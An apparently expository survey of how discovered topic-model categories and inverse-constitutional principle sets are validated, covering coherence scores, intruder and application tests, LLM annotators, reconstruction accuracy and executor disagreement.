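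The two human tasks also disagree about the obituary topic, which has a high rating of 2.60. Lau and colleagues had found similar cases. In one, raters overlooked the stray word "loch" in a business topic, but people in the intruder test picked it instead of the real intruder.

A different panel of readers could change the results considerably. One D-VAE topic consisted of terms about fungi, such as "basidia" and "hyphae". Workers who knew the words rated it 2.6 on average, and those who didn't rated it 2.1. When Hoyle and colleagues removed all answers from people who did not know a topic's words, D-VAE's human scores rose, and so did most of the correlations between automated and human scores, with the highest reaching 0.59. The best false discovery rate fell only to about one in six, so unfamiliar words explain part of the disagreement but not most of it.

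Hoyle and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should start from who will use the topics and for what purpose, because collections and analysts vary. The same applies to principle sets. A principle such as "select the response that distinguishes the holding from dicta" (an invented example) would probably look like jargon to most crowdworkers, but a lawyer would understand it.

### Experts who had to write a label

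Crowdworkers who look at word lists are very different from researchers who use topic models in their work. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, ran a more realistic test on tweets about Australian politics. They fitted LDA and MetaLDA, a model that uses word embeddings to cope with short texts. Four Australian researchers with different political views then each wrote 780 topic labels in their own words, or "NA" if they could not think of one. Doogan and Buntine preferred this to asking whether a topic *could* be labelled, because people are poor judges of how well they would do a task they have not tried.

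None of the coherence scores correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic, or with how often their labels agreed. For example, the experts could not label an LDA topic that began with "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black". Its NPMI was the ninth highest of 60 topics, presumably because colour words often occur together.

Each of these tests covered 130 topics or fewer. With 130 topics, a correlation of 0.3 would normally be significant, so a test of that size should have had a good chance of detecting a link as strong as the ones Hoyle and colleagues found. But a count of zero to four experts is a coarse measure, which weakens any correlation. The study is good evidence that the scores were of little use for these tweets, but it doesn't establish that the scores were unrelated to what the experts could label.

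Doogan and Buntine also had two experts read the thirty most representative tweets for each of 120 topics and write a label for the tweets. These labels sometimes had little in common with the labels for the topics' words. The experts labelled one topic "Gun control" based on the words "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control", but its tweets were about the Foreign Interference Act. A test that shows people only the words would not have revealed the mistake, as with the topic of moon and stars in the poems.

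In one analysis, NPMI with counts from Australian news articles did correlate with how well the two labels matched, at 0.825 among the top quarter of LDA topics. That is only about fifteen topics, and the result did not recur for MetaLDA. It may be a fluke, or a reference collection in the right dialect may help.

The scores, which researchers often use to choose the number of topics in a model, also disagreed with one another. Average NPMI was highest at 60 topics with Wikipedia as the reference collection, and at ten with the Australian news articles. By C_v, the best number was 50 for LDA and 200 for MetaLDA. MetaLDA had the higher NPMI when averaged over each model's best topics, but LDA had the higher NPMI over all topics, so a developer could have found a standard score to support either model.

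### A reversed ranking in 2026

Prouteau and colleagues repeated the comparison in March 2026 with six methods, including two popular embedding-based ones, Top2Vec and BERTopic. The philosophy of science articles they used are full of technical terms, but their ten annotators were philosophy students trained in the field, so unfamiliar words should have mattered less than they did for crowdworkers.

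Top2Vec had the highest C_v, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the lowest score on the intruder test, 0.693. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_v, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest intruder score, 0.900. Across all six methods, the rank correlation between C_v and intruder score was -0.6. Choosing a method by C_v would therefore have meant choosing the one whose topics made the least sense to the annotators. However, the confidence intervals were wide, and six methods are too few to conclude that C_v is misleading in general.

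One explanation may be how each method picks its words. Top2Vec takes the words whose embeddings lie closest to the centre of a group of documents, and these could be specialised terms that appear in similar contexts without forming an obvious theme. BERTopic prefers words that are frequent in one group of documents and uncommon elsewhere. Prouteau and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also took their word counts from the philosophy articles themselves, and Röder and colleagues had found that C_v matched human judgements better with counts from Wikipedia (0.731 against 0.628).

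Prouteau and colleagues also examined a second type of score, topic diversity, which is the number of different words among the top words of all topics divided by the total number of top words. If ten topics with ten words each contain 80 different words, diversity is 0.8. No human test of diversity existed, so the researchers devised the task with eight words from one topic or two, which they call Topic Word Mixing. Half the lists contain the top eight words of one topic, and the other half contain the top four words of each of two similar topics. The program puts one topic's words in bold in the mixed lists, so that annotators don't have to sort the words themselves, and four random words in bold in the single-topic lists.

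Diversity scores matched human judgments better than C_v scores did. Top2Vec had almost no repeated words, with a diversity of 0.98 to 1.00, and also had the best mixing score, 0.800. The match was weaker among the other methods. CFMF had more diverse topics than its embedding-based version, CFMF-emb, but annotators found CFMF-emb's topics easier to tell apart. CFMF-emb had the second-best mixing score, 0.746, and the other four methods had scores similar to one another.

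The mixing score depends on coherence as well as distinctness, because an annotator who sees eight words from one muddled topic may well decide that they come from two. This makes Top2Vec's result harder to interpret, since its topics did badly on the intruder test but came first on mixing. The words in different Top2Vec topics may have differed so much that annotators could separate them without seeing a clear theme in either topic.

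### Why a validated score can stop working

NPMI tracked human judgments of the topics early researchers had, but the relationship weakened after the methods that produce topics changed. A score measures a property that accompanies quality, such as frequent co-occurrence, and a new method can produce more of that property without the quality. Selection makes this worse, because developers who keep the highest-scoring version also keep versions that score highly for the wrong reasons, such as D-VAE's obscure vocabulary. Hoyle and colleagues raise the possibility that this is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

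*When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) reports the same instability in models of topics that change over time, where the link between traditional coherence scores and human judgment varied widely across models and datasets. *ProxAnn* (2025) repeats the criticism that coherence scores exaggerate the differences between topics. In *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics*, Rahimi, Naacke and colleagues (2023) responded by proposing new scores based on language models.

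Researchers still use the old scores. *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (2025) justifies NPMI by its reported correlation with human judgment, although BERTopic is a newer kind of method than those used in the original validation. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) acknowledges the scores' limitations but reports NPMI, C_v and UMass because they are widely adopted. This is understandable, since readers need to be able to compare new results with older ones.

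Reconstruction accuracy, the comparable proxy for principle sets, carries the same risk. Even if it tracks human understanding for one discovery method, it may not for the next, so developers would have to repeat the comparison with people when the method changes. That need not cost much, since Hoyle and colleagues spent $2,084.91 on all their surveys, including the pilot.

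## Can people apply a discovered category to new documents?

Intruder tests and coherence scores mostly evaluate a topic by its top words, but many people who use topic models want to count the documents about each topic. A political scientist, for example, might measure how much each senator writes about health care and then compare senators. The comparison works only if different readers would put the same documents in the category and the model assigns documents roughly as those readers would.

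### Clear words, poor sorting

A model can find clear topics and still assign documents to the wrong ones. In *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017) had people check the topics that several models assigned to documents. Some models did reasonably well, and two did quite poorly.

A topic's coherence score does little to predict how well the topic fits the documents assigned to it. *Document Topic Alignment Metrics for Evaluating Topic Models* (Xin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on three collections of social media posts about health. It used an embedding model to calculate how close each post was in meaning to the top words of its assigned topic. This measure of fit had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the coherence score C_v. On posts about COVID-19 sorted into five topics, FASTopic had the highest C_v (0.403)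 and the lowest fit (0.17). BERTopic had almost the same C_v (0.395) but more than twice the fit (0.385).

The fit measure is automated, though it correlated at 0.82 with people's ratings of 100 pairs of posts and topics. It doesn't settle which model sorts best, because FASTopic came second of the five when Xin and colleagues measured how much closer posts were to their own topic than to the other topics on average.

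Even when the sorting is good, a topic can be interpreted in two ways. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, describe a topic from US senators' Facebook posts with the top words health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental and medicare. Most readers would probably call it "healthcare". After reading the posts, the researchers labelled it "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". The label matters because finding that female legislators talk more about health care has different implications from finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

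*ProxAnn* adapts the example to a study of political donations, where the topic could be read as either health care or medical research. If senators who receive money from a drug company write more about the topic, they might be arguing for wider insurance coverage or for research grants that would benefit the donor.

Readers of published studies often can't check the label given to a discovered category. Ying and colleagues found 20 articles in three leading political science journals that mentioned topic models between January 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen printed lists of topic words, and 11 of those gave no other evidence of what the topics meant.

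### Testing labels that researchers wrote

Ying and colleagues tested labels by asking strangers to match them to documents. They fitted a model with 100 topics to the senators' posts, and members of the team independently labelled every topic after reading its top words and 50 representative posts. They kept the ten domestic policy topics and the ten military and foreign affairs topics on which their labels were most consistent. For comparison, research assistants labelled the same topics from the top words alone. The assistants called the team's "Equal Pay for Women" topic "Working Class" and its "Student Loan/Debt" topic "Economy".

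Trained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then did two kinds of task, each showing a post about domestic policy and four labels. In the label intrusion task, three labels belonged to the topics most associated with the post, and the worker tried to find the one that did not. In the optimal label task, only one label belonged to the post's main topic, and the worker tried to pick it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both. Workers completed 8,800 tasks at eight cents each.

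| Task | Wrong labels came from | Correct with the team's labels | Correct with the assistants' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion | Domestic policy | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Label intrusion | Military and foreign affairs | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label | Domestic policy | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Optimal label | Military and foreign affairs | 96.4% | 91.8% |

The labels based on reading the posts did better when the alternatives were similar. After correcting for guessing, the intrusion scores in the first row are 0.60 and 0.32. The difference disappears when the intruder comes from a distant subject, because even a vague label such as "Economy" rules out "Islamic Extremists". As with intruder words, easy alternatives can make a poor label look good. A test of principles would have the same problem if it asked people to tell a principle about politeness from one about computer code, when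 the real difficulty is telling politeness from respect.

Even with the better labels, people made mistakes in about three of ten intrusion tasks within domestic policy, although the researchers had picked topics they agreed on. Ying and colleagues advise caution about such fine distinctions. They also decline to set a pass mark, since a low score may only mean that the documents are hard to read. They regard checks designed for a particular study as the gold standard. For example, one earlier study confirmed that senators who chair a committee issue more press releases on its subject.

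These tasks don't show what category readers would form for themselves. Ying and colleagues were wary of letting workers choose the labels, because workers who see one document may prefer a specific label even when the topic is much broader. *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021) describes a test without labels. For each of 200 pairs of topics, two annotators saw ten sample tweets from each topic and then assigned ten tweets to one topic or the other. An annotator could do this by resemblance alone, without putting the category into words.

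### Testing categories that readers form themselves

*ProxAnn* combines the two approaches in an application test, in which each reader works out a category from examples, names it and applies it to new documents. The test imitates qualitative content analysis, a method in which researchers read texts, develop categories from them and then use the categories to code more texts. It has three steps:

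1. **Label.** The reader sees seven example documents and 15 keywords from one topic and writes a label for the category.
2. **Fit.** The reader sees seven new documents, one at a time in random order, and scores how well each fits the category, from 1 ("No, it doesn't fit") to 5 ("Yes, it fits").
3. **Rank.** The reader puts the new documents in order, from most to least representative of the category.

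Readers who saw only the documents with the highest scores for a topic might form too narrow a category, such as "banning AR-15s" instead of "gun control". The researchers therefore drew the examples from all documents above a cut-off, favouring those with higher scores. They spread the new documents evenly over the topic's range of scores and always included one that the model rated almost unrelated to the topic. They also included a review of kitchen sponges in the ranking step, which helped to catch people who weren't reading.

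The study compared three models on about 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. The oldest was LDA, as implemented in MALLET, a long-established program. The second was CTM, a neural model that uses embeddings of whole documents. It is unrelated to the correlated topic model, also abbreviated CTM, that Chang and colleagues tested. The third was BERTopic, which groups documents by their embeddings.

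For each collection, the researchers sampled eight topics per model, for a total of 48, and matched them so that the subjects were similar across models. They recruited at least four people per topic through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and at least three per topic remained after careless ones were removed. Each person worked on only one topic.

### How far readers agreed

The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. The figures below are averages over topics.

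| Collection | Source of the categories | Alpha, fit | Alpha, rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia | BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| US bills | LDA | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| US bills | CTM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| US bills | BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia | Known labels | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The last row is a reference set of six categories built from Wikipedia's subject labels, such as video games. The researchers used it in a pilot to tell whether low agreement came from muddled categories, confusing instructions or a task that was too hard. Readers agreed closely on these categories, so people can evidently do the task when the category is good. In that pilot, alpha on the fit task was 0.59 for LDA and 0.64 for CTM. Most of the gap between those figures and 0.80 is probably due to the topics.

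That argument doesn't apply to the bills, which had no reference set. An alpha of about 0.3 could reflect poor topics or the difficulty of classifying legislation without legal training. A test of discovered principles would have the same problem if it used, say, medical conversations but took its reference principles from small talk.

Readers disagreed about one of the worst topics from the bills, even though its top words, which included "student", "school", "education" and "higher", seem coherent. One reader labelled it "K-12 federal education legislation", another "High School Student Initiative" and a third "Educational reform and students' welfare". The new documents included a bill on community colleges, which the model had assigned entirely to this topic. The four readers' scores for the bill had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.66, which on this scale means that they gave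 it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Alpha for the topic was -0.16, which means the readers agreed less than they would have by chance. All four had understood the words but disagreed about what the category covered.

In other cases, readers agreed with one another but not with the model. Readers' ratings for a BERTopic topic about horse and dog breeds had an alpha of 0.72, and they gave an article on the Field Spaniel an average fit of 4.57 out of 5. The model scored it only 0.34 out of 1. This category is clear to people, but the model's document counts for it would be wrong. The equivalent for principles would be a rule that people all apply the same way but the executor applies differently.

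The agreement figures have two weaknesses. When nearly all of a topic's documents plainly fit, the correction for chance can make alpha low despite high raw agreement, as it can for principles that seldom apply. *ProxAnn* cautions against using alpha to compare models for this reason, and LDA's lead over CTM on the fit task was reversed in the pilot. The instructions may also have raised agreement. The researchers told people to give the answers they thought most others would agree with, and paid a bonus to those whose rankings were close to the group's. Someone who thought a topic was about medical research might have answered as if it were about health care because they expected others to. A test of whether readers share a principle should probably ask for their own interpretation.

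### The older model holds up

The researchers preferred to compare the models by how well readers' scores matched each model's ordering of the documents. On Wikipedia, LDA did best, followed by CTM and then BERTopic, which had negative correlations for several topics. On the bills, CTM did best. The researchers conclude that LDA, which dates from 2003, performs at least as well as its modern equivalents.

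The result depends partly on the measure. BERTopic places each document in one group and only approximates the finer scores, which puts it at a disadvantage when readers rank documents by how well they fit a topic. When the researchers reduced the question to whether a document belonged to the topic, BERTopic tended to agree with readers better than the other models did. With only eight topics per model and collection, small differences mean little. The comparison also omits newer methods in which a language model writes a description of each topic, although these are the most similar to principle discovery.

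### A language model as one of the readers

The same study tested whether a language model could do the readers' job. The model, which the researchers also call ProxAnn, writes a label from the same examples and keywords, then scores the new documents against its own label. To rank the documents, it compares them two at a time, and a statistical procedure combines the results into an order. The researchers ran each sequence five times and averaged the answers.

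They then applied a test from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely the model and that person match everyone else. Suppose two readers give a document 4 and 5, the left-out reader gives it 3, and the model gives it 4.2. The model is closer to the other two readers on this document. The model's advantage probability is the share of documents on which it does at least as well as the left-out person, averaged over people.

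The test gives the model a small allowance because a model is cheaper than a person. The allowance here is 0.1, so if there are no ties, the model passes if, against at least half the people, it wins on significantly more than 45% of documents. A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

Seven documents per person are too few for this test, so the researchers joined the answers of people who had worked on different topics into three composite annotators, each covering 168 documents. (A later version of the test, by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, doesn't require the same people to label every item.)

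GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, passed the test for individual documents in both collections. Its advantage probability was 0.56 for Wikipedia and 0.65 for the bills on the fit task, and 0.68 and 0.71 on the ranking task. The smallest Llama model scored only 0.22 and 0.30 on the fit task. People agreed less about the bills, which made a single person easier to beat, so the higher figures there don't necessarily mean that GPT-4o mini judged bills better. Omar and colleagues recommend running such tests only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The averages for the bills meet that standard, but the education topic falls far below it.

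The evidence is weaker for finding the best topics, which is the main reason developers would want such a model. The researchers ranked topics by how well fit scores matched the topic model's ordering, once using people's scores and once using GPT-4o mini's. The two rankings correlated at 0.22 for Wikipedia and 0.31 for the bills. One person's ranking correlated with that of the others at 0.41 and 0.09, so a single human reader isn't a reliable judge of topics either. NPMI's correlations with the human ranking were -0.15 and 0.01, too weak to be useful.

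The wording of a label can also change how the model applies it. Readers described one topic as former Major League Baseball players or an American baseball league, while GPT-4o mini called it "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements". Every reader gave 5 to an article about a little-known pitcher, but the model gave it 3.22, perhaps because he had achieved less.

*ProxAnn* acknowledges that its readers were crowdworkers rather than experts with a research question, and that all the texts were in English. The researchers had also adjusted the prompts using the Wikipedia pilot. A more basic limitation is that the model replaces one annotator, while the clearest sign of a bad category is disagreement among several. Four people revealed the problem with the education topic by giving it four different labels. A model that wrote one sensible label and applied it consistently would not have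 revealed it.

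## How are discovered principle sets checked today?

*ProxAnn* tested topics by having people apply them to new documents. Developers of principle sets usually have a language model apply the principles instead. The main evidence for Inverse Constitutional AI is reconstruction accuracy, the share of the annotators' choices that the model reproduces when given the principles.

### How many choices a list recovers

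Findeis and colleagues gave a model the discovered list and compared its choices with those it made when asked simply to pick the better response. They first used artificial datasets, each built from three known rules. One dataset used rules that language models should neither strongly favour nor oppose, such as preferring cats to dogs. Another rewarded truthful, helpful and polite responses, and a third reversed those choices. They then used human judgements from AlpacaEval, from Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots) and from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics.

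| Data | Pairs judged | Recovered without a list | Recovered with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, neutral rules | 30 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Artificial, usual preferences | 30 | 100% | 92.2% |
| Artificial, reversed preferences | 30 | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, one user | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, another user | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% |
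| PRISM, group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The executor was GPT-3.5-Turbo for the artificial data and GPT-4o for the rest, both older OpenAI models. The figures are averages over six runs. Only the AlpacaEval lists were tested on pairs that had not been used to discover them.

GPT-4o did slightly worse on ordinary AlpacaEval judgements with the list than without it. Findeis and colleagues expected no gain, because developers train such models on similar preferences. The researchers see the benefit in having a list that people can read. But 68.5% is weak evidence about the list, since the model does better without one. Findeis and colleagues also say the prompt in this experiment relies on the model's own knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the list.

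Giving the executor an irrelevant list of principles helps show how much the real list contributes. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Unlocking Transparent Alignment Through Enhanced Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction*, did this with rules such as preferring cats to dogs. On conversations that annotators had compared for harmlessness, the executor recovered 56.6% of their choices with the irrelevant list and 60.65% with a list from the original algorithm, so the principles' content accounted for only about four points. The gap was much wider on artificial data with built-in rules, where the irrelevant list scored 62.5% and the algorithm's list scored 92%.

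The reversed AlpacaEval data is a harder test because the executor's usual preferences conflict with the reversed labels. The list had a large effect, raising the score from 26.9% to 66.4%. But flipping all the answers GPT-4o gives without a list yields 72.3%, so the whole list did worse than the single rule of picking the worse response. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may push the model into an "opposite persona", which then also decides pairs that no principle covers. If so, the score shows that the list conveyed a general direction, but the individual principles may have mattered little.

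The results for individuals and groups are less secure. The gain is about one more correct choice out of twelve for the first Chatbot Arena user, and half a choice out of nine for the second. A list of three principles can easily fit so few choices by luck. Findeis and colleagues accept this because they wanted to explain these particular choices, not predict new ones.

The PRISM groups raise a different problem. Group A consists of annotators from one region who liked the model Mistral-7b more than other annotators did, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which Group A chose Mistral's response. A principle describing Mistral's style would therefore predict every choice, whether or not these annotators cared about style. The lists of principles for Group A favoured concise responses, which may be what the group wanted or just how Mistral writes.

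Findeis and colleagues also tested individual principles on about 13,000 pairs of responses to look for biases. The principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97.1% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and was right on 57.1% of those. The principle favouring the response that "is more concise and structured" applied to almost the same share and was right on 42.9%. The two accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if the model applying the principles had voted in opposite directions on nearly every pair. The model seems to have treated the second principle as a rule about length and largely ignored structure. Yet annotators on the same website tended to favour numbered lists. Someone who also considered structure would have voted differently, which the accuracy figure does not show.

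### From other models to human readers

Findeis and colleagues offer one argument that connects their results to people. They gave the list that had done best on the reversed AlpacaEval training pairs to two Claude models from Anthropic. With the list, Claude 3 Opus recovered 58.9% of the test choices, up from 24.2% without it, and Claude 3 Haiku recovered 59.7%, up from 36.9%. GPT-4o, which had generated the list, recovered 70.0%. The researchers conclude that their lists are not too tailored to one model and "may capture more general concepts that are also interpretable to humans".

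The first half of this conclusion is reasonable, although it rests on one list, chosen because it had performed best. The second half is much weaker. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may interpret a phrase in the same way as each other but differently from people. The list also came from reversed data, where a model can do well by adopting a contrary attitude without applying each principle as a person would. GPT-3.5-Turbo recovered only 39.5% of the reversed choices with lists from GPT-4o. That result doesn't show that people could not understand those lists, so it is hard to see why success with Claude should show that they can.

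Findeis and colleagues chose the lists in their figures for illustration (their appendix has more), so those examples don't show whether people can interpret the discovered lists. Henneking and Beger call their lists "human-readable" and "a strong interpretability artifact", but they also didn't test them on readers. They had a language model rate how well each discovered list matched the true rules, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their best list scored 5.4, but the true rules scored only 5.8 when the model compared them with themselves.

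Henneking and Beger noticed a weakness by reading the output. One principle from the original algorithm was to select the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The principle is readable, coherent and easy to apply, but it explains only one conversation.

### Checking descriptions of a network's features

Movva and colleagues check the wording of their descriptions more directly. Their sparse autoencoder summarises the difference between two responses with about four active features out of 32. To name a feature, GPT-5 compares the responses in five pairs where the feature is strongly active and writes a short description of how they differ. It repeats this with different samples to produce five candidate descriptions.

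Another model, GPT-5 mini, then applies each description to 300 other pairs. It answers +1 if the first response has more of the feature, -1 if the second has more, and 0 if neither does. Fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the network's own values:

`fidelity = corr(z_i, a_i)`

Here `z_i` is the feature's value for pair i and `a_i` is the model's answer. Movva and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest fidelity. They drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features.

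This is an application test with a model as the reader, but the pass mark is low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, and a description at that level accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues report high fidelity for most features but warn that a short description rarely captures a feature fully, and they recommend reading examples alongside it.

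They then tested how well the features predict preferences, measured by AUC. This is the probability that a predictor scores a random pair in which annotators chose the first response above a random pair in which they chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model, a network trained to predict preferences directly. This is a strong result for four active features per pair. But the predictor used the features' numerical values, not their descriptions, so its AUC would be the same if every description were wrong.

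One check tests faithfulness, which reconstruction accuracy doesn't measure. In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators explained why they preferred a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same response pairs, and found at least one match for 60.4% of them. When given four randomly chosen inactive features instead, it still found a match for 33.3%. Treating 33.3% as the chance rate gives a corrected score of (0.604 - 0.333)/(1 - 0.333), or about 0.41. The features are somewhat related to the reasons people gave, though the model was a lenient judge.

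Researchers have also used a description to correct training data. On Chatbot Arena, responses that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often than others of the same length. The researchers examined these pairs and found many of the refusals appropriate. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its overall performance did not suffer.

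A description can also be accurate about the text but suggest the wrong reason for annotators' choices. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. From the description alone, a reader might infer that the annotators were indifferent to the environment, though three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

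The only direct human check was a small one that Movva and colleagues call a "sniff test". Three outside machine learning researchers rated 47 descriptions, and the majority considered all of them interpretable. The researchers said whether they could easily tell if a response fitted a description, but did not have to show that they could.

### Borrowed principles and extracted values

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) selected principles instead of discovering them. They collected 495 rules from Anthropic's published constitution, public consultations and psychological theories of values, and cut these down to 185. A language model rewrote each rule to begin "Choose the response that". As the main human check, the researchers compared every rewritten principle with its original and corrected 11.5% of the rewrites.

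For each principle, a small model, Llama-3-8B, chose between the two responses in 1,800 conversations. On average, it agreed with the human choice 57.8% of the time, or about 0.16 after correction for guessing. The most successful principle was "Close Caregiving", at 62.5%. Few annotators can have been thinking about caregiving when they compared chatbot responses, so this principle, too, probably predicts choices without being faithful to the reasons for them.

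The odds of agreement were also 27% higher for positively worded principles, such as "most reliable", than for negatively worded ones, such as "least unreliable". Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as 27% more likely to match human preferences, but odds are not probabilities. If a negative principle agreed with people 55% of the time, odds 27% higher would mean about 61%. The comparison was mostly between different principles rather than two wordings of the same one, so some of the effect may come from their content.

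To remove redundant principles, the researchers drew a graph linking principles whose choices were correlated, then kept a few that were stable and well connected. They trained one model on 58 Anthropic principles and another on 15 selected this way. The model trained on 15 did better on two of three safety tests and almost as well on the third. This suggests that many of the 58 were unnecessary for training, but a principle that is redundant for a model might still help a person understand another principle.

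Huang and colleagues had six people check the values that a language model had extracted from 80 conversations with Claude. The reviewers judged 98.8% of the outputs (79 of 80) correct for Claude's values and 93.8% correct for the values expressed by users.

These percentages measure how often reviewers accepted the model's output. Huang and colleagues told each reviewer to think of the values they would have named, then check whether the output covered them and whether the model's reasoning made sense. Reviewers who can see a plausible answer may accept it even if they would have written something else. If the model had labelled a conversation "professionalism", a reviewer could agree without considering "efficiency" or "respect". Huang and colleagues asked for approval because they did not expect people to produce exactly the same labels, but that is also a reason to measure how much people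 differ. They did not test agreement between reviewers, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

The review revealed an ambiguity in what counts as an extracted value. If a user asks Claude to write a prayer, "religious devotion" guides the text, but it is unclear whether the value belongs to Claude. Two reviewers could both understand the label and still disagree about whether it applies. The review covered only the labels for single conversations. It did not cover the hierarchy of groups into which the researchers sorted those labels, which is mostly what readers of the study see.

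### One list, several decision rules

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), including Findeis, give the most thorough examination of these lists so far in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They argue that a list of principles is not yet a rule for making decisions, and they separate three roles that earlier work tended to combine. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator, here a model rather than a person, applies each principle to each preference pair to produce votes. The executor turns the list or its votes into a final choice.

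An invented case shows why the executor matters. Suppose three principles apply to a pair:

| Principle | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Select the more concise response | 58% | A |
| Select the more formal response | 60% | A |
| Select the response that answers every part of the question | 70% | B |

A majority vote picks A by two to one. A priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks B. A language model given the same list might pick either. Someone who completely understood the three principles therefore still could not say which response the list supports.

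Clifford and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built a list of 30 principles for each of the 18 combinations of three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six language models. They calculated each executor's reconstruction accuracy on pairs held back from discovery, and how often every two executors made the same choice. Besides the language model and the two voting rules, they tried a decision tree, which checks one vote after another, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees. The table also includes ICAI+, their revised method for finding principles.

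| Executor | Accuracy, original method | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original method, the language model and the majority vote made the same choice on about 73% of pairs. If each executor picks the first response half the time, which is a fair assumption because the researchers balanced the order of the responses, guessing would give 50%. The corrected agreement is then

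(0.73 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.46

With only two possible choices, exactly one executor is right whenever they disagree. The averages imply that they disagreed on about 27 of every 100 pairs, with the language model right on about 15 and the majority vote on about 11. If the language model were following the same rule and merely avoiding mistakes, it would have been right in nearly all of these cases. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it decides which principles matter, interprets vague wording and adds criteria of its own. If so, some of the reconstruction accuracy comes from the model rather than the list.

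The results for single principles support this. On AlpacaEval with DeepSeek v3.1, at least half of the 30 principles applied to none of the 128 test pairs. In training, half had applied to about two or fewer of the 520 pairs, so their accuracy was almost meaningless. Average accuracy was 88.0% in training and 59.4% on the test pairs. The language model still recovered 68.0% of the test choices with this list, although at least half of the principles can have contributed little to that result. Findeis and colleagues' usual 10% minimum for coverage would have excluded such principles. Clifford and colleagues instead added whichever principle most improved the majority vote on the training pairs.

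The decision tree did worst, although it may seem the easiest executor for a person to follow. Clifford and colleagues prove why a tree is poorly suited to imitating a majority vote. Suppose an odd number d of principles all vote. A branch can safely end in "A" only after it has found (d + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could overturn the result. Each such branch therefore covers at most one in 2^((d+1)/2) of the possible combinations of votes. Half of all combinations should end in "A", so the tree needs at least 2^((d-1)/2) branches, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A person can count 29 votes quickly, so the form of a rule matters as well as the wording of its principles.

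Two lists of principles can also fit the same data equally well but explain it differently. Findeis and colleagues had accepted this possibility, and Clifford and colleagues give an example from PRISM. A list discovered by DeepSeek recovered 65.7% of the test choices, and one discovered by GPT-4o mini recovered 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were so close. The first ten principles on DeepSeek's list include expressing understanding of the user's concern and focusing on relationships, while the first ten on GPT-4o mini's list include giving practical advice on cash flow and recommending regular maintenance. A company's idea of what its annotators wanted would therefore depend heavily on which of the two models it used.

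### One principle, different votes

The executor can only combine votes, and models also disagree about the votes themselves. Clifford and colleagues sampled ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply them. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both thought it did, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time. (The paper's summary of its contributions gives 73.0%, but that is the figure for ICAI+ in its detailed results.)

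Some of this disagreement is noise. When the same model applied the same principles again, it repeated its vote only 80.5% of the time, even with the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible. After correction for guessing, agreement was about 0.44 between models and 0.61 within one model, so differences between models add to the already considerable inconsistency within one model.

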